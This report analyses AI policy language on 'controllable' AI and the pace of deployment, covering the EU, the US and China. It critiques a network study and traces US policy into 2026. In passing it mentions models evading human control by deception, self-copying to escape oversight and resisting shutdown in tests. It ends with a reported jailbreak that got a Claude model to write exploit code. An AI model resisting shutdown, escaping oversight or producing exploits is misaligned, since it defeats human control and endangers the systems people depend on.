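# How governments and AI developers describe controllable AI and the right speed of deployment

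## What "controllable" and "pace" mean in AI policy

AI policy consists of the laws, public spending, official guidance and company promises that shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. It has grown quickly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its vocabulary is now much the same everywhere. In November 2023, China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other parties signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on the risks of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Most governments and most companies that train such models now say that AI should be safe and that people should stay in control of it.

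Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, concluded that the EU, the US and China use the same words but regulate different things. A minister who asks for "controllable" AI may want laboratory tests, an off switch, licensing or a domestic chip industry. Calls for faster AI may refer to developing new models, or only to getting existing ones into hospitals.

### Framing

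Framing is the choice of words and comparisons that presents an issue as one kind of problem and so favours one kind of remedy. The communication scholar Entman gave the standard account in *Framing* (1993), where he wrote that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, convey a moral judgement and recommend a treatment. He cited an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 per cent chose it. Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

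In AI policy, a comparison with something familiar often frames the issue. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives the main examples. If AI is seen as a tool, product liability seems the natural remedy. If it is seen as infrastructure, the remedy is safety regulation, and if it is seen as an intermediary, the remedy is the rules for online platforms. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that such comparisons are hard to dislodge once entrenched, even when people widely recognise their faults. Entman cautioned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

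### Four readings of "human control"

In a hypothetical country, a minister says that "AI must remain under human control". The tax office there uses an AI assistant, bought from a foreign company, to answer taxpayers' letters. What would have to be true of the assistant for it to be under human control?

She may mean that the model follows its operator's instructions, so the assistant does not promise refunds that the tax office never authorised, and a taxpayer cannot talk it into revealing a neighbour's file. This reading calls for technical testing. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the international standards body ISO, gives engineers a vocabulary for whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from one party to another and what resources that takes, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. The weakness of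 this reading is that a model that follows its operator's instructions will also follow a corrupt operator's.

Or she may mean that the operator can stop it, so that someone at the tax office can halt the assistant or overrule a letter before it goes out. The matching rule is a shutdown duty. It has to cover authority as well as the off switch, because an official who needs three signatures to use the switch does not have much control. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, treat human oversight as a matter of both authority and technical means, so that a responsible person can pause, restrict, correct or retire a system.

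Testing a system is different from being able to stop it, though the two are easily confused. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a study of American policy on weapons and self-driving vehicles, makes this distinction. It uses "direct control" for cases such as an operator who can override the machine's decision, and "indirect control" for the trust that people can place in its performance. Some states require direct control by law, in the form of a safety driver in the car. Either kind of control can exist without the other, so a model that does well on every test may still run where nobody can stop it.

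A government may be content with both and still want the power to keep the service off the market. In this sense of human control, the "human" is the state, which exercises control by requiring a licence or a filing (备案), the Chinese procedure for registering a company's model with the authorities. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), nobody can legally launch a model in China without first filing it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and meeting its standards. Those standards mainly cover what the model tells the public, which a test of whether the model obeys its operator would not measure.

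In the last sense, "controllable" means that the country does not depend on a foreign supplier. If the supplier's government bans exports of the model, a tax office that relies on it may stop answering letters, even though the assistant obeyed, the switch worked and the regulator had approved it. Only industrial policy helps here, through domestic chips, data centres and models, or at least a second supplier. Chinese leaders long used "controllable" in close to this sense, according to Sheehan's (2024) reading in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

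Many definitions combine several of these. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes human controllability as the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override a system, and then extends it to regulatory oversight and audit trails. This is a reasonable ideal, but it is less useful for drafting a rule, because the operator, the developer and the state can want opposite things. If the regulator orders the assistant off and the tax office wants it on, "human control" does not settle whose decision should prevail. A usable definition of controllable AI has to name the party that can direct, correct or stop it.

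Even then, control comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers whether people care about dictating what other things do or about achieving what they want, and argues that they can lose some control to systems far less capable than superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The tax office could approve every letter the assistant drafts and find, a few years later, that none of its staff can handle a difficult case unaided. It would still control the assistant, but it probably wouldn't control its own work.

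### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes Chinese texts harder to interpret. For example, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and criminal misuse. Chinese translations usually use *anquan* in both names.

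Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, uses the British case to argue for a separate Chinese word for security, *anbao* (安保). Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, follows earlier work on AI assurance in using safety for the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security for the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car with no broken part may still misread the road, which is a safety problem. If an attacker slips in a software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles, a security failure causes a safety failure. Zhao worries that reviewers who have one word for both may check the list of hazards thoroughly but never ask how the company verifies its updates. He argues that Chinese engineers have to redraw the distinction every time because of their vocabulary, but does not claim they are unaware of it.

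The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators differ in which they choose. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, translated a draft Chinese standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The original title contains *anquan* twice, and the translators rendered it once within "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". They noted that the standard was mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where most English writers on AI would now say "safety".

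Analysts disagree about whether China shares the fear of catastrophic accidents. In December 2024, leading Chinese developers signed a pledge whose own English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security". China Media Project warns against reading Western concerns into it, since China's official standards list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a later standards roadmap that shows growing concern over loss of control of AI. These findings are compatible, because the Chinese word for safety also means security. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which is meant, which is clumsy but probably the honest solution.

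### Three kinds of pace

People who argue about whether AI is moving too fast often don't specify which kind of pace they mean. Development pace is how fast developers train more capable models. Release pace is how soon developers put a trained model into use, inside the company or among the public. Adoption pace is how fast firms, public bodies and ordinary people start using existing AI.

The hypothetical minister can want every tax office to have the assistant by spring and also want her regulator to spend three months examining any new model before the public gets it. She can also believe that nobody should train far more capable models until someone knows how to test them. These views are consistent because the assistant is already well understood, unlike a model that somebody may train next year.

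Governments combine the three differently. The European Union's AI Act requires sellers of "high-risk" systems to document them and manage their risks, on a timetable that the Union has since revised, while other EU programmes push manufacturers, banks and hospitals to use more AI. Britain accepted all 50 recommendations of a 2025 plan that Prabhakar and colleagues describe as being about the capacity for wider adoption. That gives little indication of how fast the British government wants anyone to train frontier models. Sheehan reports that policy advisers in China like to quote an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which favours fast development. China's filing requirement, however, acts as a check on release.

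Fast adoption and slow development are compatible goals, but achieving both may be difficult. Customers' payments can finance the next round of training, so fast adoption tends to speed up development. Delaying a public release does not slow development much if the company's own researchers are already using the model to build its successor.

### Five levels of commitment

A speech and a statute can contain the same sentence about human control. To keep them apart, the chapters that follow use a scale of five commitment levels. The scale is this report's own and has no official standing. Here it is for one invented subject, the ability to shut a model down:

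1. Statement of aim: a president tells a conference that people must always be able to switch AI off.
2. Voluntary pledge: six developers sign a letter promising to build a shutdown mechanism into every model they release.
3. Published procedure with trigger and action: one of the six publishes a rule that if a model resists shutdown in more than one test in a thousand, the company will withdraw it until engineers have fixed the fault. (A promise of this shape is an if-then commitment.)
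4. Legal duty: a parliament obliges developers to demonstrate shutdown to a regulator before release.
5. Enforced legal duty: the regulator catches a developer that skipped the demonstration, fines it and takes the model off the market.

The Bletchley Declaration is at the lowest level because it placed no new requirements on its signatories. The top two levels are easy to confuse. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but Prabhakar and colleagues point out that it sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

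The scale measures how firmly a commitment binds, not how good it is. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that detail and legal force can vary independently, and they cite Singapore, whose voluntary frameworks describe practices in detail but carry no penalties for ignoring them. A vague statute ranks above a precise company procedure on this scale, though it may well have less effect.

### Pledges, conduct and silence

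Developers' conduct needs to be recorded separately from their commitments, because commitments alone can mislead readers about which company is more cautious. A developer with a good published procedure can release a model before finishing the tests it requires, while a rival with no published policy can hold a model back for two months because its engineers disliked what they saw.

A government's signature is also weak evidence that it believes what it signed. Sheehan notes that China had many other reasons to sign at Bletchley, including a fear of being excluded from international rule-making. Similarly, a published rule doesn't show that companies follow it. According to the translators' note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the final version of the Chinese standard, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given cutthroat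 competition and how quickly Chinese companies produce new models.

Governments also write official texts for an audience. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) draws on 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, and warns that national strategies often go beyond what a state can carry out in the near term. The study treats such material as evidence of how governments present AI. That presentation can shape what counts as a policy problem, but it does not show whether policies have been implemented.

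Translation can change the apparent strength of a commitment as well as its subject. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership issued a major policy plan with one clause on AI safety. In the official English version, the clause reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." An English reader could take the official wording as a promise to monitor AI and Sheehan's as a promise to regulate it.

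Silence in published documents is hard to interpret. Prabhakar and colleagues mark a provision "absent" only when a defined search of a country's documents supports that finding, and "not scorable" when the search cannot settle the question. Otherwise a government would lose marks for publishing in a language the assessor reads badly. A law that never mentions AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own) may still cover them through general duties on risk. A developer may also test shutdown regularly without publishing anything about it.

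## 2023 and 2024: governments adopt the same words for different aims

Between October 2023 and May 2024 governments settled on a common official vocabulary for AI, including the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". President Joe Biden used it in the title of an executive order on 30 October 2023. By the following May the United Nations General Assembly had used the same three adjectives in the title of a resolution, which it adopted by consensus and so without a formal objection from China. Leaders and ministers at a summit in Seoul then used them again. But governments sought quite different things in the main texts of those months, only one of which was binding on any company.

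### The American executive order

Biden's order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying mainly to government. The main exception was that the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

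Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government what they were training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how those weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

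If a red team found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the company would have to report the finding and whatever it had done about it, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model the next day. On the five-step scale this is a legal duty (level 4), although only a duty to inform. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law on supplies for national defence, and a successor could withdraw the order without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

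Biden asked much less of other countries. He directed the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American developers had made earlier in 2023, and the Commerce Department to work with allies on technical standards.

Biden wrote that the "rapid speed" of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and he set no limit on the pace of development. He stated the principle that AI should be tested before use, but set no waiting period before release. He also wanted government agencies to adopt AI faster. The order discouraged them from imposing blanket bans on generative AI and directed them to give staff access to it, with safeguards, at least for experiments and routine work.

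### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They worried that people would misuse frontier models and that the models themselves might not do what people intended ("unintended issues of control"). They resolved to study these risks together, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each signatory would build its own "risk-based policies", which might differ with national circumstances and laws, so every government could carry on with what it had already planned. In *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts called the result "a landmark agreement recognising a shared consensus", and there probably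 was one, but only at level 1.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss the testing of models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the Union issued a longer statement the next day. China joined neither. It therefore used the same vocabulary as the other governments but took no part in the testing arrangements, whether by its own choice or the hosts'.

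At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They backed the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that research and test models, and took note of the safety pledges that companies made at the summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' text and the ministers' text.

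The ministers went a little further. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the threshold at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This is a weak voluntary pledge (level 2). It falls short of an if-then commitment because the ministers promised only to look for the threshold.

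Neither summit proposed that developers train models more slowly or wait between finishing a model and releasing it. At Bletchley the signatories cited the "rapid and uncertain rate of change" as a reason to understand the risks sooner. In Seoul the leaders wanted to "accelerate" the science of AI safety, while the ministers intended to support AI adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance. This may be part of why so many governments could sign, since those that feared the pace of development and those that wanted to win a race could both ask for more research.

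### How Guo and Zhang turned policy texts into networks

To compare how governments use the same words, Guo and Zhang looked at which other words appear with them in official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They expected existing institutions to describe fears about AI in terms of what they already knew how to administer: certified products in Europe, risks managed sector by sector in the United States, and social stability in China.

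Their corpus mixes laws, executive orders and strategies. They name only three of the documents: the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a proposal for international rules. Software cleaned the texts and joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single units, or tokens. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, another program split the Chinese texts into words using a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms.

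The program then slid a 15-token window across each text, one token at a time. Two words that fell inside the same window counted as occurring together. Guo and Zhang chose 15 tokens to roughly match the length of a complex policy clause.

Raw counts of this kind mislead, because very common words will often meet by accident. Guo and Zhang corrected for this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

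PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows containing x, and P(x, y) is the share containing both words. In an invented corpus of 1,024 windows, "safety" appears in 256 (1/4), "health" in 128 (1/8) and both in 64 (1/16). That is twice the 32 windows expected by chance, so PMI is log₂ 2, or 1. The divisor is −log₂ (1/16), or 4, so the NPMI is 0.25. A score of 1 would mean that the words always appear together, 0 that they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 that they never appear together.

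Guo and Zhang drew a link between two words when their NPMI was high enough. For a few very common words, such as "AI" and "safety", they also kept links based on raw counts, because NPMI tends to be lower for common words. One of their two main measures of a word's place in the network was degree centrality, the share of the other words to which it has a link. The top American score, 0.388 for "risk", corresponds to 19 links out of a possible 49.

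Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how important those linked words are. Each word's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a few links to high-scoring words can raise it more than many links to low-scoring ones. In the European network, "high risk" has 18 links and "conformity assessment", the EU procedure that checks a product against legal requirements before it is sold, has only nine. But those nine links connect it closely to other procedural terms, and its eigenvector score is twice that of "high risk". Guo and Zhang read a high degree as a sign of what a government sees as the problem, and a high eigenvector score as a sign of how it exercises power.

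These are the leading words in their summary table:

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links (degree centrality) | high risk 0.367; AI system 0.327; right 0.306; fundamental rights 0.306; trustworthy AI 0.286 | risk 0.388; AI 0.367; right 0.367; privacy 0.347; automated system 0.327 | *anquan* 0.286; AI 0.245; model 0.225; exploration 0.163; service provider 0.163 |
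| Best-placed links (eigenvector centrality) | conformity assessment 0.455; notified body 0.451; quality management 0.451; technical documentation 0.399; documentation 0.243 | education 0.437; employment 0.401; finance 0.401; justice 0.385; health 0.357 | generated or synthetic 0.484; label 0.460; content 0.421; add 0.402; service provider 0.345 |
| Close to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health 0.517; security 0.319; trustworthy AI 0.270; information security 0.202; internal market 0.194 | robustness 0.383; reliability 0.342; risk mitigation 0.225; auditor 0.225; freedom 0.216 | stability 0.242; testing 0.226; rights and interests 0.225; threat 0.214; filing 0.196 |

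(A notified body is an organisation that carries out conformity assessments. The summary table translates the fourth Chinese eigenvector word as "identifiers", but the appendix shows that it is the verb "add".)

Guo and Zhang present the bottom row as the five closest words, but the fuller tables show that they included two lower-ranked words, both of which fit their theory. "Filing" is the eleventh-closest word to *anquan*. In the European texts, "internal market" is the ninth-closest to "safety", just behind "fundamental rights", which they left out.

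From these networks, Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as a service whose output the state must keep stable. They call this lack of a common object "structural incommensurability" and argue that it prevents agreement on principles from producing matching rules. They report that all three of their predictions were confirmed, which slightly overstates their results. For example, they expected "bias" to sit close to "safety" in the American texts, but it is not among the 20 words nearest to it.

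### Do the three really govern different things?

The European result is the best supported. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European corpus, a large sample, and 715 of them also contain "safety". This pairing fits the AI Act, which repeatedly refers to protecting "health, safety and fundamental rights". The cluster around conformity assessment also fits, since the Act requires that procedure before some systems can be sold.

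The American result is much weaker. Because the windows overlap, a single mention of a word appears in 15 of them. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, and "safety" also appears in 14 of the windows for "robustness" and 12 of those for "reliability". So the claim that American officials see safety as an engineering property is based on one mention of each word, possibly in the same sentence. "Finance", which shares second place in the eigenvector ranking, appears six times in the whole corpus.

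It is also unclear which American texts Guo and Zhang counted. Their corpus has 209 uses of "automated system" and 151 of "AI". The Federal Register text of Biden's order has "automated systems" twice and "AI" several hundred times, so the corpus can hardly include the full order, even though they name it as an example. The counts are a far better fit for a White House guide to protecting the public from automated systems. But NITRD's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a federal research programme's notice of the guide, dates it to 4 October 2022, before the study's period begins.

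Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* singles out criminal justice, employment, education and health in its passage on sensitive uses. These match four of the five American words with the highest eigenvector scores. Words score higher on eigenvector centrality when they often appear together, as words in a list do. If the Blueprint is in the corpus, the American model of sector-by-sector regulation may largely reflect that one guide's list.

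The American network probably describes the Biden years, although the study came out a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. "Privacy" appears 72 times and "discrimination" 49 times. "Right" has 18 links in the American network and 15 in the European one, which fits poorly with the idea that Americans focus on markets and Europeans on rights.

For China, Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political vocabulary, but their own figures don't support this. *Anquan* has 14 links, the same number as "safety" in both the European and the American networks. The appendix also gives betweenness centrality, which is the natural measure of a bridge because it shows how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, almost the same as "safety" in the American texts (0.050) and far below the Chinese word for "R&D" (0.298).

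The window counts give better support to their reading of China. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, 128 of which also contain *anquan*. That is a closer association than the one between "health" and "safety" in Europe, even though its NPMI is less than half as high. *Anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that almost every word appears near it, which lowers the scores. NPMI values can rank words within one country, but comparing them between countries means little.

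Another problem is that Guo and Zhang take the fusion of safety and security as a sign of how the Chinese state thinks, when the Chinese word *anquan* means both. In the European texts, "security" is the second-closest word to "safety". A fairer test would have merged the two English words and compared the networks again. The networks might still have differed, because no word in the European texts has the role that "stability" has in the Chinese texts.

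The 15-token window may also cover different amounts of text in different languages. Guo and Zhang do not say how large their corpora are, but solving the NPMI formula for the total number of windows gives about 7,400 for the EU, 2,000 for the United States and 6,200 for China. Since the window moves one token at a time, each corpus has roughly as many tokens as windows. These corpora are very small, given that the AI Act alone runs to tens of thousands of words.

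The most likely explanation is that the software discarded most of the English words before it started counting. The terms in the appendix make up about 96 per cent of the American tokens and 80 per cent of the European ones, but only about 35 per cent of the Chinese. If the software did discard those words, 15 American tokens could span a long paragraph and 15 Chinese tokens only a sentence or two, so words counted as neighbours in an American text might not be counted as neighbours at the same distance in a Chinese one. "Accelerate" appears 22 times in the Chinese list, while neither English list contains a word for speed. This could reflect a difference in policy or only the filtering.

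The comparison also mixes genres. The AI Act is a statute, the Blueprint is a guide without legal force, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a diplomatic proposal. Statutes are full of procedures, so a statute will probably contain more about certificates and documentation than a guide will, whoever wrote them. Guo and Zhang could reasonably reply that genre is part of the finding, since American institutions produced guides where European ones produced a law, but that difference is obvious without a semantic network.

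Even perfect networks would not show that the three governments regulate different objects. A cardiologist and an insurer use "heart" alongside very different words, but both mean the same organ. Frontier models are a clear counterexample to that claim. Biden's order identified them by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act uses the same measure with a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a term that occurs 132 times in the European corpus. In Seoul, American and European ministers signed the same list of dangers that such models might pose. China signed only the looser description at Bletchley, so its overlap with the other two is smaller.

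A weaker version of the conclusion holds. The same word leads to different procedures in each place, and the results do not transfer from one to the other. A company that has filed a chatbot in China has shown the authorities how the chatbot answers certain questions. A European assessor would learn little from that about whether a company's hiring software meets the AI Act. Guo and Zhang accept that officials can read and understand each other's texts, and suggest "mechanisms of translation" between the systems. They also concede that policy texts describe an ideal that practice may not match.

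An earlier comparison they cite, by Luna and three colleagues (2024), also supports the weaker version. According to Guo and Zhang, Luna and colleagues found that countries agree on abstract goals and terms such as "safety" and "risk", but not on procedures and enforcement. This is evidence that their rules differ, which is compatible with a shared object. Testing the stronger claim would require publishing the full list of documents, filtering the three languages in the same way, and checking whether the networks keep their shape when each document is left out in turn.

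## The United States, January 2025 to August 2026: speed as policy, with exceptions

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending the requirement that developers tell the government about their largest models. For more than a year afterwards, his administration treated slowness as the main danger in AI. In June 2026, it barred all foreign nationals from two of the most capable American models in a letter it did not publish.

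### From "AI safety" to "AI opportunity"

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order to replace Biden's. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits free markets and research institutions for America's position, and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the order made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan. The law firm Linklaters took the repeal of Biden's order as a sign of lighter regulation.

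Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest statement of the new position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). His four priorities were to make American technology the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and protect workers. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A government editorial, VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, repeated his view that a new industrial revolution will never happen if overregulation deters innovators from taking risks. In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) thought Vance had put innovation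 above both regulation and international accords. The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement.

Vance attributed the dangers of AI to those who control it. In the passage Grabien transcribes in *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile governments of using AI to censor speech and watch users, and of stealing it to strengthen their armies. He promised to block such efforts "full stop". The Bletchley signatories had also worried that a model might not do what its makers intended.

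In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new name mainly reflected how the administration wanted to present AI, since the centre kept much of its old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

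*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, came out on 23 July. It told agencies to look for rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended research on controlling models and understanding how they work. Its reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, which made better control a way to adopt AI sooner.

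On the same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order was meant to get other countries to adopt American AI, standards and governance models, and to depend less on AI from America's adversaries. The administration now wanted faster development at home and faster adoption everywhere, and it set no waiting period before release.

### The argument from competition with China

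The argument, pieced together from the texts and speeches, begins with the claim that AI will decide which countries are rich and powerful. The export order describes AI as a foundational technology for growth, national security and competitiveness. Few people in the field would dispute that, but it leaves open how much of the advantage goes to the country that trains the best model and how much to the country that uses AI most widely.

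The second premise is that countries are in a race that China could win. Vance's remarks on censorship and surveillance explain why the winner would matter. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, observe that American politics frames AI as a winner-takes-all race and that doubters can seem unpatriotic. But a race for customers is rarely winner-takes-all, since a country can buy from several suppliers. The premise is more plausible for military uses, where a country with a temporary lead might do lasting damage to its rival.

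The argument also depends on regulation slowing American developers down. Some regulation surely does, but Vance avoids saying which by using the word "excessive" in his speech. Biden's reporting duty is a poor example because it never required a company to delay a release, so an official could have accepted the rest of the argument and still kept the duty.

The last premise is that American restraint achieves nothing because China would carry on regardless. The conclusion depends heavily on this premise, because if it is false, both countries might do better by slowing down together. The premise is doubtful as a general claim, since China already makes companies file a model before launch. It also applies mainly to harm that a rival might do. If a model helps criminals break into hospitals, or acts against its developer's wishes, the country that builds it first may also be the first one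 harmed.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that a country with a comfortable lead, unlike one level with its rival, can slow down when the systems become dangerous without falling behind. But this requires a government that can recognise when that point has come and has some means of slowing down. In January 2025 the administration gave up the reports that would have helped it recognise that point.

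Accepting every premise would still leave room for oversight that hinders China more than it hinders American companies. The administration kept four kinds:

- Voluntary testing, mainly through CAISI, which gives officials information without obliging a developer to wait for them.
- Security for model weights, because a rival who steals the weights gets the model without the cost of training it. The Action Plan proposed that government and developers work on this together.
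- Procurement rules. A further order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A company that does not sell to the government can ignore them.
- Export controls, chiefly on advanced chips.

The administration removed some rules even in these areas. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had capped chip exports by country and would have put model weights on the list of controlled goods. None of the four kinds of oversight was designed to let an official stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans.

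### The order of 2 June 2026

By the spring of 2026 officials were worried about cyberattacks. In April Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected partners. Models like it could find software flaws that people had overlooked for years, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic wanted the partners to strengthen their defences before the technology spread. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of innovation without guardrails. That slightly overstates the change, since Anthropic says its own work with the government on pre-release testing goes back almost two years.

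Trump planned to sign an order on pre-release reviews of AI models on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. The draft gave the government 90 days with each model, which companies reportedly feared would delay products and keep them from sharing models with allied governments that do their own testing. According to The Washington Times (2026), accounts of the dispute name Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as opponents and OpenAI as a supporter. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

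The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* keeps the administration's usual language. It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and wants the best technology "deployed rapidly". It then gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, a central part in AI policy. Officials had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

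1. Government experts build a secret set of tests for a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
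4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can repair their systems early.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days for the review, which comes before the first outside partners get the model. News reports often described it as a 30-day review before public release. Under the order, a developer could comply with a review of a few hours, and could give its partners the model months before releasing it to the public.

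The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still saw a notable turn away from earlier policy, because the administration had accepted that government might need a role in the release of powerful models. Two days before the June suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should go further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

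Some critics thought the order went further than its wording suggested. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that the "covered" label "isn't voluntary at all". He is right about the label, but the order attaches no duty to it, so a company that ignored it would break no rule. The larger worry is what officials could do with a list of dangerous models under other laws. The ban on licensing covers only what that section of the order authorises, so it left all existing powers untouched.

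### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, from accessing either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

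Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported the jailbreak, as CNN found and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

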